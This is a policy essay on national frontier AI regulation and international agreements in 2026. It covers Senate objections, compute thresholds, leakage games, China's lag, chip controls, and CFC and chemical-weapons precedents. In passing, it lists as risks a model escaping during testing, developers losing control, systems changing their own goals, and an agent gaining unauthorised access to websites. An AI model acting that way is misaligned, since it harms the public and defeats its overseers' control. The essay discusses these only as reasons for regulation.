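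Warner sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The details suggest that the companies' promises did not kill the bill, even though the two events coincided.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. None of these reasons depends on the Accord, which the White House released later that day. Cruz was working on a bill of his own with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks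 stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported early that morning that the two senators' talks had stalled.

A single objection had blocked another safety bill two weeks before the Accord. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and proposed a committee to study it. One senator can stop a bill under this procedure whether or not companies have promised anything, so neither failure is strong evidence of how many senators were in favour.

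The response of Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, is better evidence of crowding out. He did not commit to any legislation after the White House meeting, and Roll Call reports that he instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews. Trump said the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves because they were "outstanding people". Both men had resisted new rules before the Accord, so the Accord may have given them an argument without changing their position. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw self-imposed rules as a way to start a longer process that state legislatures could join, which is closer to the stepping-stone view.

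Demand for AI law continued after the Accord. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was making the FRONTIER Act stricter. The new version would override only less strict state laws and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. A stricter bill may still fail, because Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds they would need to overcome a veto.

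### What the order of events can show

The same developers made largely the same promises to governments on both sides of the Atlantic, but the legal results were very different. The EU imposed binding duties, Britain waited, California rejected one bill and passed another, and Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the start of December 2026. Promises alone cannot explain these differences, which clearly also depended on existing plans for legislation, the power of a governor or a single senator to block a bill, and each government's wish to attract AI companies.

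A more serious difficulty is that public alarm can produce both promises and laws. Suppose companies make promises in 80 percent of alarmed years and 20 percent of calm ones. Suppose also a law passes in 40 percent of alarmed years and 5 percent of calm ones, whatever the companies do. If alarmed and calm years are equally common, a law will pass in 33 percent of the years with promises and only 12 percent of the years without them. The promises will appear to almost triple the chance of a law, even though they have no effect on it.

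The same pattern could appear even if promises crowded out some laws. If promises reduced the chance of a law by a quarter in every year, laws would still pass in about 25 percent of the years with promises, twice the rate in the other years. Measuring the effect would require comparing years or places with similar levels of alarm, and the AI record has too few of them.

Alarm was high in 2026. WLRN links the new bills to the attack on Hugging Face, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and AI executives' calls to slow down. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* connects Warner's bill with executives' warnings and voters' anxiety. Warner's July bill would have set up voluntary incident reporting, while the one he brought to the floor in September made it compulsory. The incidents are a more obvious cause of that change than any company promise.

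Company frameworks almost certainly helped to shape the European Code and the laws in California and New York, which share wording and structure with them. The evidence on why the laws passed is weaker. Each American law is milder than a bill that the same legislature had already passed, SB 1047 in California and the original RAISE Act in New York. If those bills had no chance of a governor's full support, the milder laws were better than none. But if either governor would have accepted a strict law had the company frameworks not provided a milder alternative, the frameworks helped to prevent a ban on releasing dangerous models.

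A mild law can also be a step toward a stricter one. Within about a year of SB 53's signing, New York set a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, Illinois required audits, and Congress began to consider a power to suspend development. Whether states can keep tightening their laws depends largely on Trahan's disputed change. Her version would still let a state impose the ban that New York dropped, whereas the July version would have put the whole subject under federal control for at least three years.

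## What national regulation can do without a treaty

A state law binds only developers that do business in that state, and a federal law only those that do business in the United States. Such laws would still cover most frontier AI development. According to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent. The research group Epoch AI found that every model that led its index of AI capabilities between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. In those years the US government could have set rules for all the leading models without any other country's agreement.

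A government can also act much faster at home than it can negotiate abroad. In June 2026 the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request. Dean Ball, who proposed licensed private regulators and has since joined OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that this amounted to compulsory licensing. He complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

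A statute would be more durable than such orders. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the same administration spent its first year dismantling the safety frameworks it inherited from Biden.

### Rules triggered by computing power

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a country could regulate developers through the computing power they use. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to tell the government first. Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, but officials can check it before training starts. Smaller training runs would need no notice, though the resulting models would still need testing before release.

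The duties begin with reporting and become stricter as models become more capable:

| | What companies report at first | What the government could require later |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans for a very large training run | A risk assessment, and eventually official approval before training starts |
| Security | How they protect the training process and the model weights | Fixed standards, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels |
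| Data centres | Large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign customers | Usage reports, audits and inspections |
| Release | The results of their own safety tests | Independent tests, and official permission to release |

An auditor can check a company's chips without learning what the company is working on. In one method that Belfield describes, the auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

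The government would encourage companies to take part by allowing only those that accept oversight to buy large numbers of the newest AI chips. This is a much stronger incentive than California's fine of up to $1 million, because a developer without chips cannot train a frontier model. Stockpiling would not help for long, since each generation of chips is out of date within a few years.

Belfield sees these domestic rules as the foundation for an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would harmonise national standards and check compliance. Under the agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the newest chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The aim is to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers with lax rules. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China. The domestic rules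 would come first and could work before either the agency or the agreement existed.

The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more computing power, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if training methods improved a lot. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the 10²⁶ threshold already misses important models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but calls the figure speculative. In a later Epoch comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 took roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a seventeenth of the threshold, while Grok 4 may have taken 5 × 10²⁶. Belfield expected regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few models. These figures are a reason to lower it instead, or to regulate the largest developers whatever the size of each model, as Ball proposed.

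### A careful company with a foreign rival

The main objection to national regulation is leakage. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The earlier race between two developers shows what he might be worried about. Suppose one developer is now foreign, and the government fines the domestic one 1.5 for going fast. The fine lowers the domestic developer's payoff for going fast from 4 to 2.5 against a careful rival, and from 2 to 0.5 against a fast one. In each cell, the domestic developer's payoff comes first.

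| | Foreign company is careful | Foreign company goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic company is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Domestic company goes fast | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 2 |

The domestic company now does better by being careful whatever its rival does. The foreign company pays no fine and still does better by going fast, so the domestic company earns 1 and the foreign one earns 4. Without the law, each would have earned 2.

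The government can change this if the foreign company wants to sell in its market. Suppose the government shuts out any developer that skips the safety work, and the foreign company would lose M in sales as a result. The foreign company would then earn 4 − M by going fast against a careful rival, which is less than 3 if M is greater than 1. In that case, both companies are careful and each earns 3.

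This works only if the penalty depends on how the company behaves. If a government denies a foreign company chips regardless, the company's payoff falls by the same amount whether it is careful or fast, so it still prefers to go fast. The ban may slow the company down, but doesn't give it a reason to do more safety work. US controls on advanced chips for China work this way. Belfield's agreement would instead offer access in return for compliance.

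The example leaves out the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Suppose that each developer that goes fast imposes an expected harm of h on the domestic public, and that the companies ignore it. Without a law, both go fast, and the country ends up with 2 − 2h, counting its company's earnings and the harm to its public. With a law that restrains only its own company, it ends up with 1 − h. The law is worth having if

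1 − h > 2 − 2h, or h > 1.

If the danger is large enough, then, a country gains from restraining its own developer even though the foreign one keeps racing. Leakage makes this harder. If a fraction a of the harm prevented at home reappears abroad, perhaps because customers and researchers move to the foreign company, the condition becomes

(1 − a) × h > 1.

If half of the harm reappears, a one-sided law is worth having only if h is greater than 2. If all of it reappears, the law is never worth having. A one-sided law against a very large danger is therefore worth having unless leakage is close to complete.

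### How far behind is China?

The example also assumes that the two developers are equally strong. A developer with a lead can spend some time on safety and still be ahead. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 differ on whether Chinese models are falling further behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought the gap was widening and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts this with an independent index that showed a roughly stable gap, and adds that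 CAISI probably has a political agenda. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months.

Other figures make China look much closer. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on a set of tests and Anthropic's 83.4.

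A 3 percent gap in test scores can amount to a gap of several months. If the best score on a test has risen by only two points in seven months, a developer seven months behind will be two points behind. Scores often rise this slowly when the best models already get most of a test right. The gap in months is more useful to a legislator, who has to decide how long a law can hold developers back.

A seven-month lead would cover the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. But the delays add up if the rule applies to every generation of models. If each delay lasted 90 days and foreign developers were not delayed, the lead would disappear during the third delay.

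But foreign developers might slow down too. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies made much of their progress through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware notes that several of the companies deny this. If they did rely on distillation, slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy, and the United States would keep part of its lead.

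### Models that anyone can download

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights, and no government can recall the copies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that one such model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. American AI researchers run it on their companies' machines, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

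Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. If dangerous abilities spread at the same pace, a law requiring American companies to filter out requests for help with weapons would keep those abilities from a determined criminal for about four months. They might spread more slowly, since CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost as good as the top American models at mathematics but further behind in cybersecurity. Still, Leicht expects in *Locked Down* that today's frontier risks will eventually reach open models on ordinary consumer hardware unless somebody intervenes.

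A government could ban businesses from using a foreign model that had not passed its tests. Banks and hospitals would probably obey, but criminals would not. It may be more useful to prepare for the model, for instance by using the best domestic models to find and fix software flaws before it arrives. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include such defences among the steps the United States can take by itself. They also want the country to extend its lead over China, to gain more time to manage the risks.

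### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies face some restraint, unlike the foreign developer in the game. Seventeen of them signed safety commitments in December 2024 that repeat some of the Seoul pledge word for word. The one important difference Singer found is that the Seoul text centres on red lines and what a company must do when it reaches them, while the Chinese text puts more weight on data security and includes a line on open-source models. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and in China official backing of this kind gives an industry promise more force.

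Zhang and colleagues report that a July 2025 update attracted five new companies and asked signatories to look harder at how people might misuse AI in frontier fields. Companies have been weaker at following through. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge has published the safety framework it promised, although five signatories from other countries have not either. A survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published the results of any risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not released the results.

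Chinese law is stricter than American law in at least one respect. Since August 2023, developers have had to register public-facing models that could sway public opinion, and the models must pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mostly covers content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", and currently does little about catastrophic risk. But the authorities can already use it to block a model's release, and they could add tests for weapons and loss of control. A national standards committee names both dangers in a framework that is not yet binding.

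Chinese officials can also move quickly. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security concerns. An American law cannot make China use these powers against catastrophic risk, but a Chinese developer that skips safety work may not always be free to release the resulting system.

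### Conditions for entering a market

European countries have already made AI companies meet conditions before they can sell there. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about a month, until the company gave users more control over their data and introduced an age check. Other companies have held products back, blaming European regulation. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-processing Llama models from the EU, and Apple delayed its AI features there. These disputes were about privacy and competition, so they are only indirect evidence of how developers would react to safety rules.

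There is little public evidence that frontier developers have moved training abroad to escape a safety law. These laws are still new and fairly light, so this does not show that developers would stay under a strict one. Moving training would not help much to avoid a rule that applies at the point of sale. The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company puts on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

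Most countries are too small to use this power alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy adviser who thought that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". LaForge and Orr propose that middle powers address this problem by setting joint conditions for market access.

The game shows why countries have to combine their markets. Suppose a developer would earn 4 by going fast and a country accounts for 10 percent of its sales. Shutting the developer out takes away 0.4, which is less than the 1 needed to change its choice. Three such countries acting together take away 1.2. Each could impose the condition through its own law. PYMNTS adds that LaForge and Orr want these countries to share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, which would make the condition cheaper to enforce.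 They hope for a joint safety agenda by the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Shutting out a developer also hurts the countries that do it, because their own businesses lose a useful product. Each member of the coalition would be tempted to let the company in while the others kept it out, so the group would have its own collective-action problem. A company that gives its model away also may not care much about losing sales. Brookings notes that no middle power can match the United States or China across all of AI technology, and advises that the middle powers' joint effort "should remain modest". Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that safety advocates should stop asking these countries to lead on global governance and instead help them pursue their national interests.

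### Control over chips

Some middle powers have more influence over the chips developers need to buy. Many steps in making advanced AI chips each depend on one to three companies, and Belfield places the key ones in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export list each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Forethought imagines a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. They could, in principle, ask for safety conditions in the same way.

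Restricting chips appears to slow developers down. Tom's Hardware, relaying Reuters, reports that Zhipu postponed model releases after the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies. But an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence believes Chinese researchers are learning to get more out of the hardware they have, which would weaken the controls. DeepSeek is also switching to Huawei chips, which are still far less powerful than Nvidia's. Huawei's next chip performs up to 2 quadrillion operations a second, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. This advantage could shrink if Huawei produces enough chips to make up for their lower speed.

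### Which harms one country can reduce

A national law does most about dangers that begin with a domestic developer, and less about those that begin abroad:

| Danger | What one country can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic developer's model escapes during testing | Require secure test environments and stop unsafe work | Mistakes and breaches that inspectors miss |
| Spies steal a domestic developer's weights | Require better security before further training | Theft by the most capable states |
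| A criminal misuses a domestic company's AI service | Require filters and checks on customers | The criminal can switch to an open-weight model |
| A criminal misuses a foreign open-weight model | Fix software flaws and control access to dangerous materials | The model stays available |
| A foreign developer loses control of its model | Restrict its chips, set conditions for market access and prepare defences | Most of the danger, if the developer needs neither |

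The theft of model weights deserves early attention because it can undo the other protections. A foreign developer that steals a model gets its abilities without doing the safety work. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop organised cybercriminals. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing weights from American companies. Congress could require developers to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and he expects members of both parties to support such a law, perhaps enough to override a veto.

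The last danger in the table is the hardest for one country to reduce. A foreign developer seven months behind will probably reach the same dangerous abilities whatever the law requires of its American rivals. Those rivals could use the seven months to find out which safeguards work and publish the results. This would help if the foreign developer had been skipping safety work because of the cost, since it could copy the results cheaply. It would do much less to restrain a secret military project or a developer that does not believe in the danger.

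## Whether national rules help or hinder an international agreement

A national law can do little about a developer abroad, so its effect on the chances of a treaty may matter as much as what it achieves at home. Early national action could help by showing good faith. In early December 2026, Chinese AI experts meeting in Hong Kong rejected Anthropic and OpenAI's calls to slow AI development. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, thinks scientific evidence and market conditions should guide progress, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. If a US law already held those companies back, their appeals would be harder to dismiss as a trick to keep China behind.

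National rules also produce inspectors, tests and records that a treaty could use, and they give regulated companies a reason to want foreign rivals bound too. Belfield expects existing government institutions to create pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and prevent free-riding, where a country benefits from others' restraint without contributing. But early action may also encourage free-riding, and a country that has already acted has less to offer in negotiations.

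### Hoel's model of a country that acts first

The economist Michael Hoel studied these drawbacks in *Global Environmental Problems: The Effects of Unilateral Actions Taken by One Country* (1991). In his model, two countries' emissions harm both of them, and one country decides to cut its emissions by more than its own interest requires.

If the countries do not negotiate, the early cut still lowers total emissions under Hoel's assumptions. The other country usually responds by cutting less, because it gains less from its own cuts once less pollution remains, but this only partly offsets the first country's cut. If the first country cuts 10 extra units, for example, the second might cut 4 fewer, so total emissions would fall by 6.

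They can rise if the countries do negotiate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to each country. Cutting x units costs country A x²/20 and country B x²/160, so A's cuts become expensive much sooner. Acting alone, each country cuts until another unit would cost it more than 1, which happens at 10 units for A and 80 for B. If they negotiate, they choose the cuts that maximise

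(A's gain over no deal) × (B's gain over no deal).

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution. It gives better terms to a country that can manage well without a deal.

| | Cut by A | Cut by B | Total cut | A's net benefit | B's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, A follows its own interest | 10 | 80 | 90 | 85 | 50 |
| Deal reached from there | 30 | 120 | 150 | 105 | 60 |
| No deal, A has committed itself to 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
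| Deal reached from there | 33 | 115 | 148 | 93 | 66 |

When A commits to cutting 20 units whatever happens, B gets 60 without any deal, as much as the original deal would have given it. B therefore holds out for better terms. In the new deal, A cuts about 3 units more and B about 5 fewer than in the original, so emissions end up higher than if A had waited.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. If the two countries had the same costs, A's early action would have increased the total cut. If A could pay B, they would choose the cheapest combination of cuts whether or not A acted early, and acting early would change only the payment. Talks can also fail, in which case A's early action cuts emissions by 10 units. If acting early does not affect the chance of a deal, it reduces average emissions unless that chance is above about 80 percent.

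A loses bargaining power because B expects it to keep cutting even if the talks collapse. A legislature can avoid some of this loss by making the most expensive parts of a law take effect only when other countries adopt similar rules. For AI, some measures may not weaken a government's bargaining position. The United States could hardly threaten to leave its developers' test environments insecure until China signed a treaty, since Americans would be among the first to suffer. A limit on the pace of development is different, because China would gain from it and the United States could credibly refuse to adopt it alone.

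AI may also differ from pollution in how rivals respond. In Hoel's model, one country's cuts never give the other more reason to cut. In an AI race, a country may be hurrying mainly because its rival is, so it would lose its main reason to hurry if the rival slowed down. But a country that wants to lead for its own sake would see the rival's slowdown as a chance to overtake.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

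In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The following year S.C. Johnson, a maker of household sprays, voluntarily stopped using CFCs. US agencies then banned most aerosols containing CFCs, and manufacturing for those uses had to stop by December 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them.

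DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it advertised a promise to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. This was an if-then commitment, but there was no agreed test for whether the condition had been met. DuPont opposed further regulation, and in the early 1980s, when new US rules looked unlikely, it largely stopped looking for substitutes.

At first the early bans made bargaining awkward, much as Hoel's model suggests. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, which would have cost them little because they had already acted. The European Community, whose companies still sold CFCs for sprays, proposed the limit on production capacity that it had already adopted, which left its factories plenty of room to produce more. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

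Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs further, and a settlement gave the agency a deadline to decide whether to do so. American producers now faced possible limits that their European and Japanese competitors might escape. In September 1986 their trade group accepted a limit on the worldwide growth of CFC production, and within days DuPont supported international controls.

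DuPont may also have expected to make money. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that an international agreement served DuPont's commercial strategy, since the company could sell the substitutes at higher prices. Both explanations depend on regulation, because a company that faced no prospect of limits would have had little reason to want its rivals limited or to develop a more expensive gas.

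Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the company would not stop producing CFCs. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

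The Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them. Barrett (2003) argues in *Environment and Statecraft* that these trade measures made joining the better choice for each country once enough others had joined. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up a fund to help them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

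The treaty came nine years after the US aerosol ban, so the ban did not bring it about by itself. The threat of further US regulation in 1986 did more, because it led the largest producer to support a treaty. The United States also still had something to offer in negotiations, because it had left refrigeration, foam and other uses mostly unregulated.

### How chemical companies helped design inspections

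The chemical industry helped work out how to inspect private companies without exposing their secrets, a problem that AI negotiators would also face. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries keep them. Negotiators in the 1980s wanted to ban possession as well, but ordinary factories handle chemicals that can also go into weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas.

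Companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods. They also wanted to protect their reputation after Iraq had used imported materials to make the gas it fired at Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians. In September 1989 industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra and supported a ban. Governments had by then begun trial inspections at working plants. The lessons from these trials and the industry's advice shaped several rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993:

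- The strictest checks apply to chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. Plants that handle small amounts of the more common ones need not declare them.
- Under "managed access", a company may cover equipment or lock away documents during some inspections, but it must try to show in another way that it is complying.
- Inspectors must protect confidential business information.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report their chemicals to a national authority, which sends declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. International inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find at the plants. Any member country can also demand a "challenge inspection" at an undeclared site, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

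The United States also acted on chemical weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old US stockpile. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped a US demand to keep a small reserve and promised to destroy every weapon after the convention came into force. Negotiators finished the text the next year. Bush's promise gave up a bargaining position, but it depended on the convention taking effect, so other governments still had a reason to conclude the agreement.

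The convention's trade rules then gave companies a reason to press for ratification. Members had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, and US manufacturers told senators that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention had less industry support than the Chemical Weapons Convention. US drug companies resisted intrusive visits, and in 2001 the US government rejected a draft inspection agreement. The government also had its own objections, so industry support might not have saved the agreement. Inspections have limits even when governments and companies accept them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but inspectors later concluded that its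 forces had used chemical weapons again.

### Where frontier AI is similar

| | CFCs | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | States made the weapons, but many private plants could make ingredients | About a dozen leading developers, which depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| Substitutes | Available within years for most uses | Armies had other weapons | No safer system that can do everything a frontier model can |
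| Military value | Small | Limited for the major powers by 1990 | Potentially very large |
| Checking | Countries report production, and scientists measure the gases in the air | Inspectors visit plants and take samples | Large data centres are hard to hide, but research and copied weights are easy to hide |

Frontier AI resembles CFCs most in its small number of producers. A few governments could reach almost all leading developers, either directly or through their chip suppliers, and trade measures could work in a similar way. Belfield's plan to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections is an AI version of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules. It would work less well against China if China could make enough good chips itself.

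A developer with strong safeguards might profit from a treaty requiring everyone to have them, just as DuPont could profit from selling a different gas. But under a ban on superintelligence, the developer would have no equally profitable replacement to sell, which makes DuPont an uncertain guide. AI companies are therefore more likely to help win a treaty on testing and incident reports than one that stops their main line of research.

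AI's military value is a more serious difference. Governments gave up CFCs without weakening their armed forces, and the leading military powers could give up nerve gas because they had nuclear and conventional weapons. Both the United States and China regard AI as a source of strategic advantage. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former US security official Chris McGuire said China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A country in that position may see a limit on AI development as a limit on its future power.

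AI also lacks the kind of physical trace that helps to detect violations of the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China without having to inspect factories. Satellites may find a large data centre from its buildings and cooling equipment, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

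### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun with a much smaller problem than limiting AI development. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

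After the presidents met in Washington that month, each government published its own account of their agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text uses AI. Neither quoted passage limits what a developer may build or defines an incident.

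In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. Chinese officials appear to have wanted more detail. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a shared definition of major risk and for rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, and what happens if they do not.

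The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This sounds broader than the Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

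The two sides had scheduled the formal November exchange for the 27th, according to UDN. In early December it was still unclear whether the exchange had taken place. Three days before the planned date, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic would bring the talks closer to regulation than a hotline does.

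But even a hotline depends on national rules, because a government cannot warn its rival about an incident that its own companies have not disclosed. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when an incident was serious enough to tell the other country. He gave the example of an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country.

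California's reporting law only partly fills this gap. Reports go to the state, and a breach of a Chinese website that injured nobody might not have to be reported. California senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that the federal government might move slowly and that his state could go first, building trust and institutions that others might adopt. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California can offer a model but cannot itself make an agreement with China.

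There may be some common ground on reporting. At the Hong Kong meeting, Gong Ke proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Gao Wen, a member of a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and opposed general limits on AI development. These advisers' views are not official negotiating positions, but they are compatible with many American proposals on testing.

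Agreement on a slowdown looks much less likely. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA quotes Trump rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened controls on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The controls may preserve the American lead, but they give China a reason to build a chip industry that a later agreement could not easily restrict. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

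### A declaration signed by governments and companies

France organised a broader effort on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and online. According to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said everyone had made commitments on independent public assessment of advanced models, alerts after serious incidents, and developers' responsibility.

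Both governments and companies endorsed the declaration. Global News's partial list of signatories includes the governments of Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, but not those of the United States or China. The companies it lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. The signatories said they would work on a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format that lets people compare models. The declaration also urges governments to develop legal frameworks that give companies certainty and protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage.

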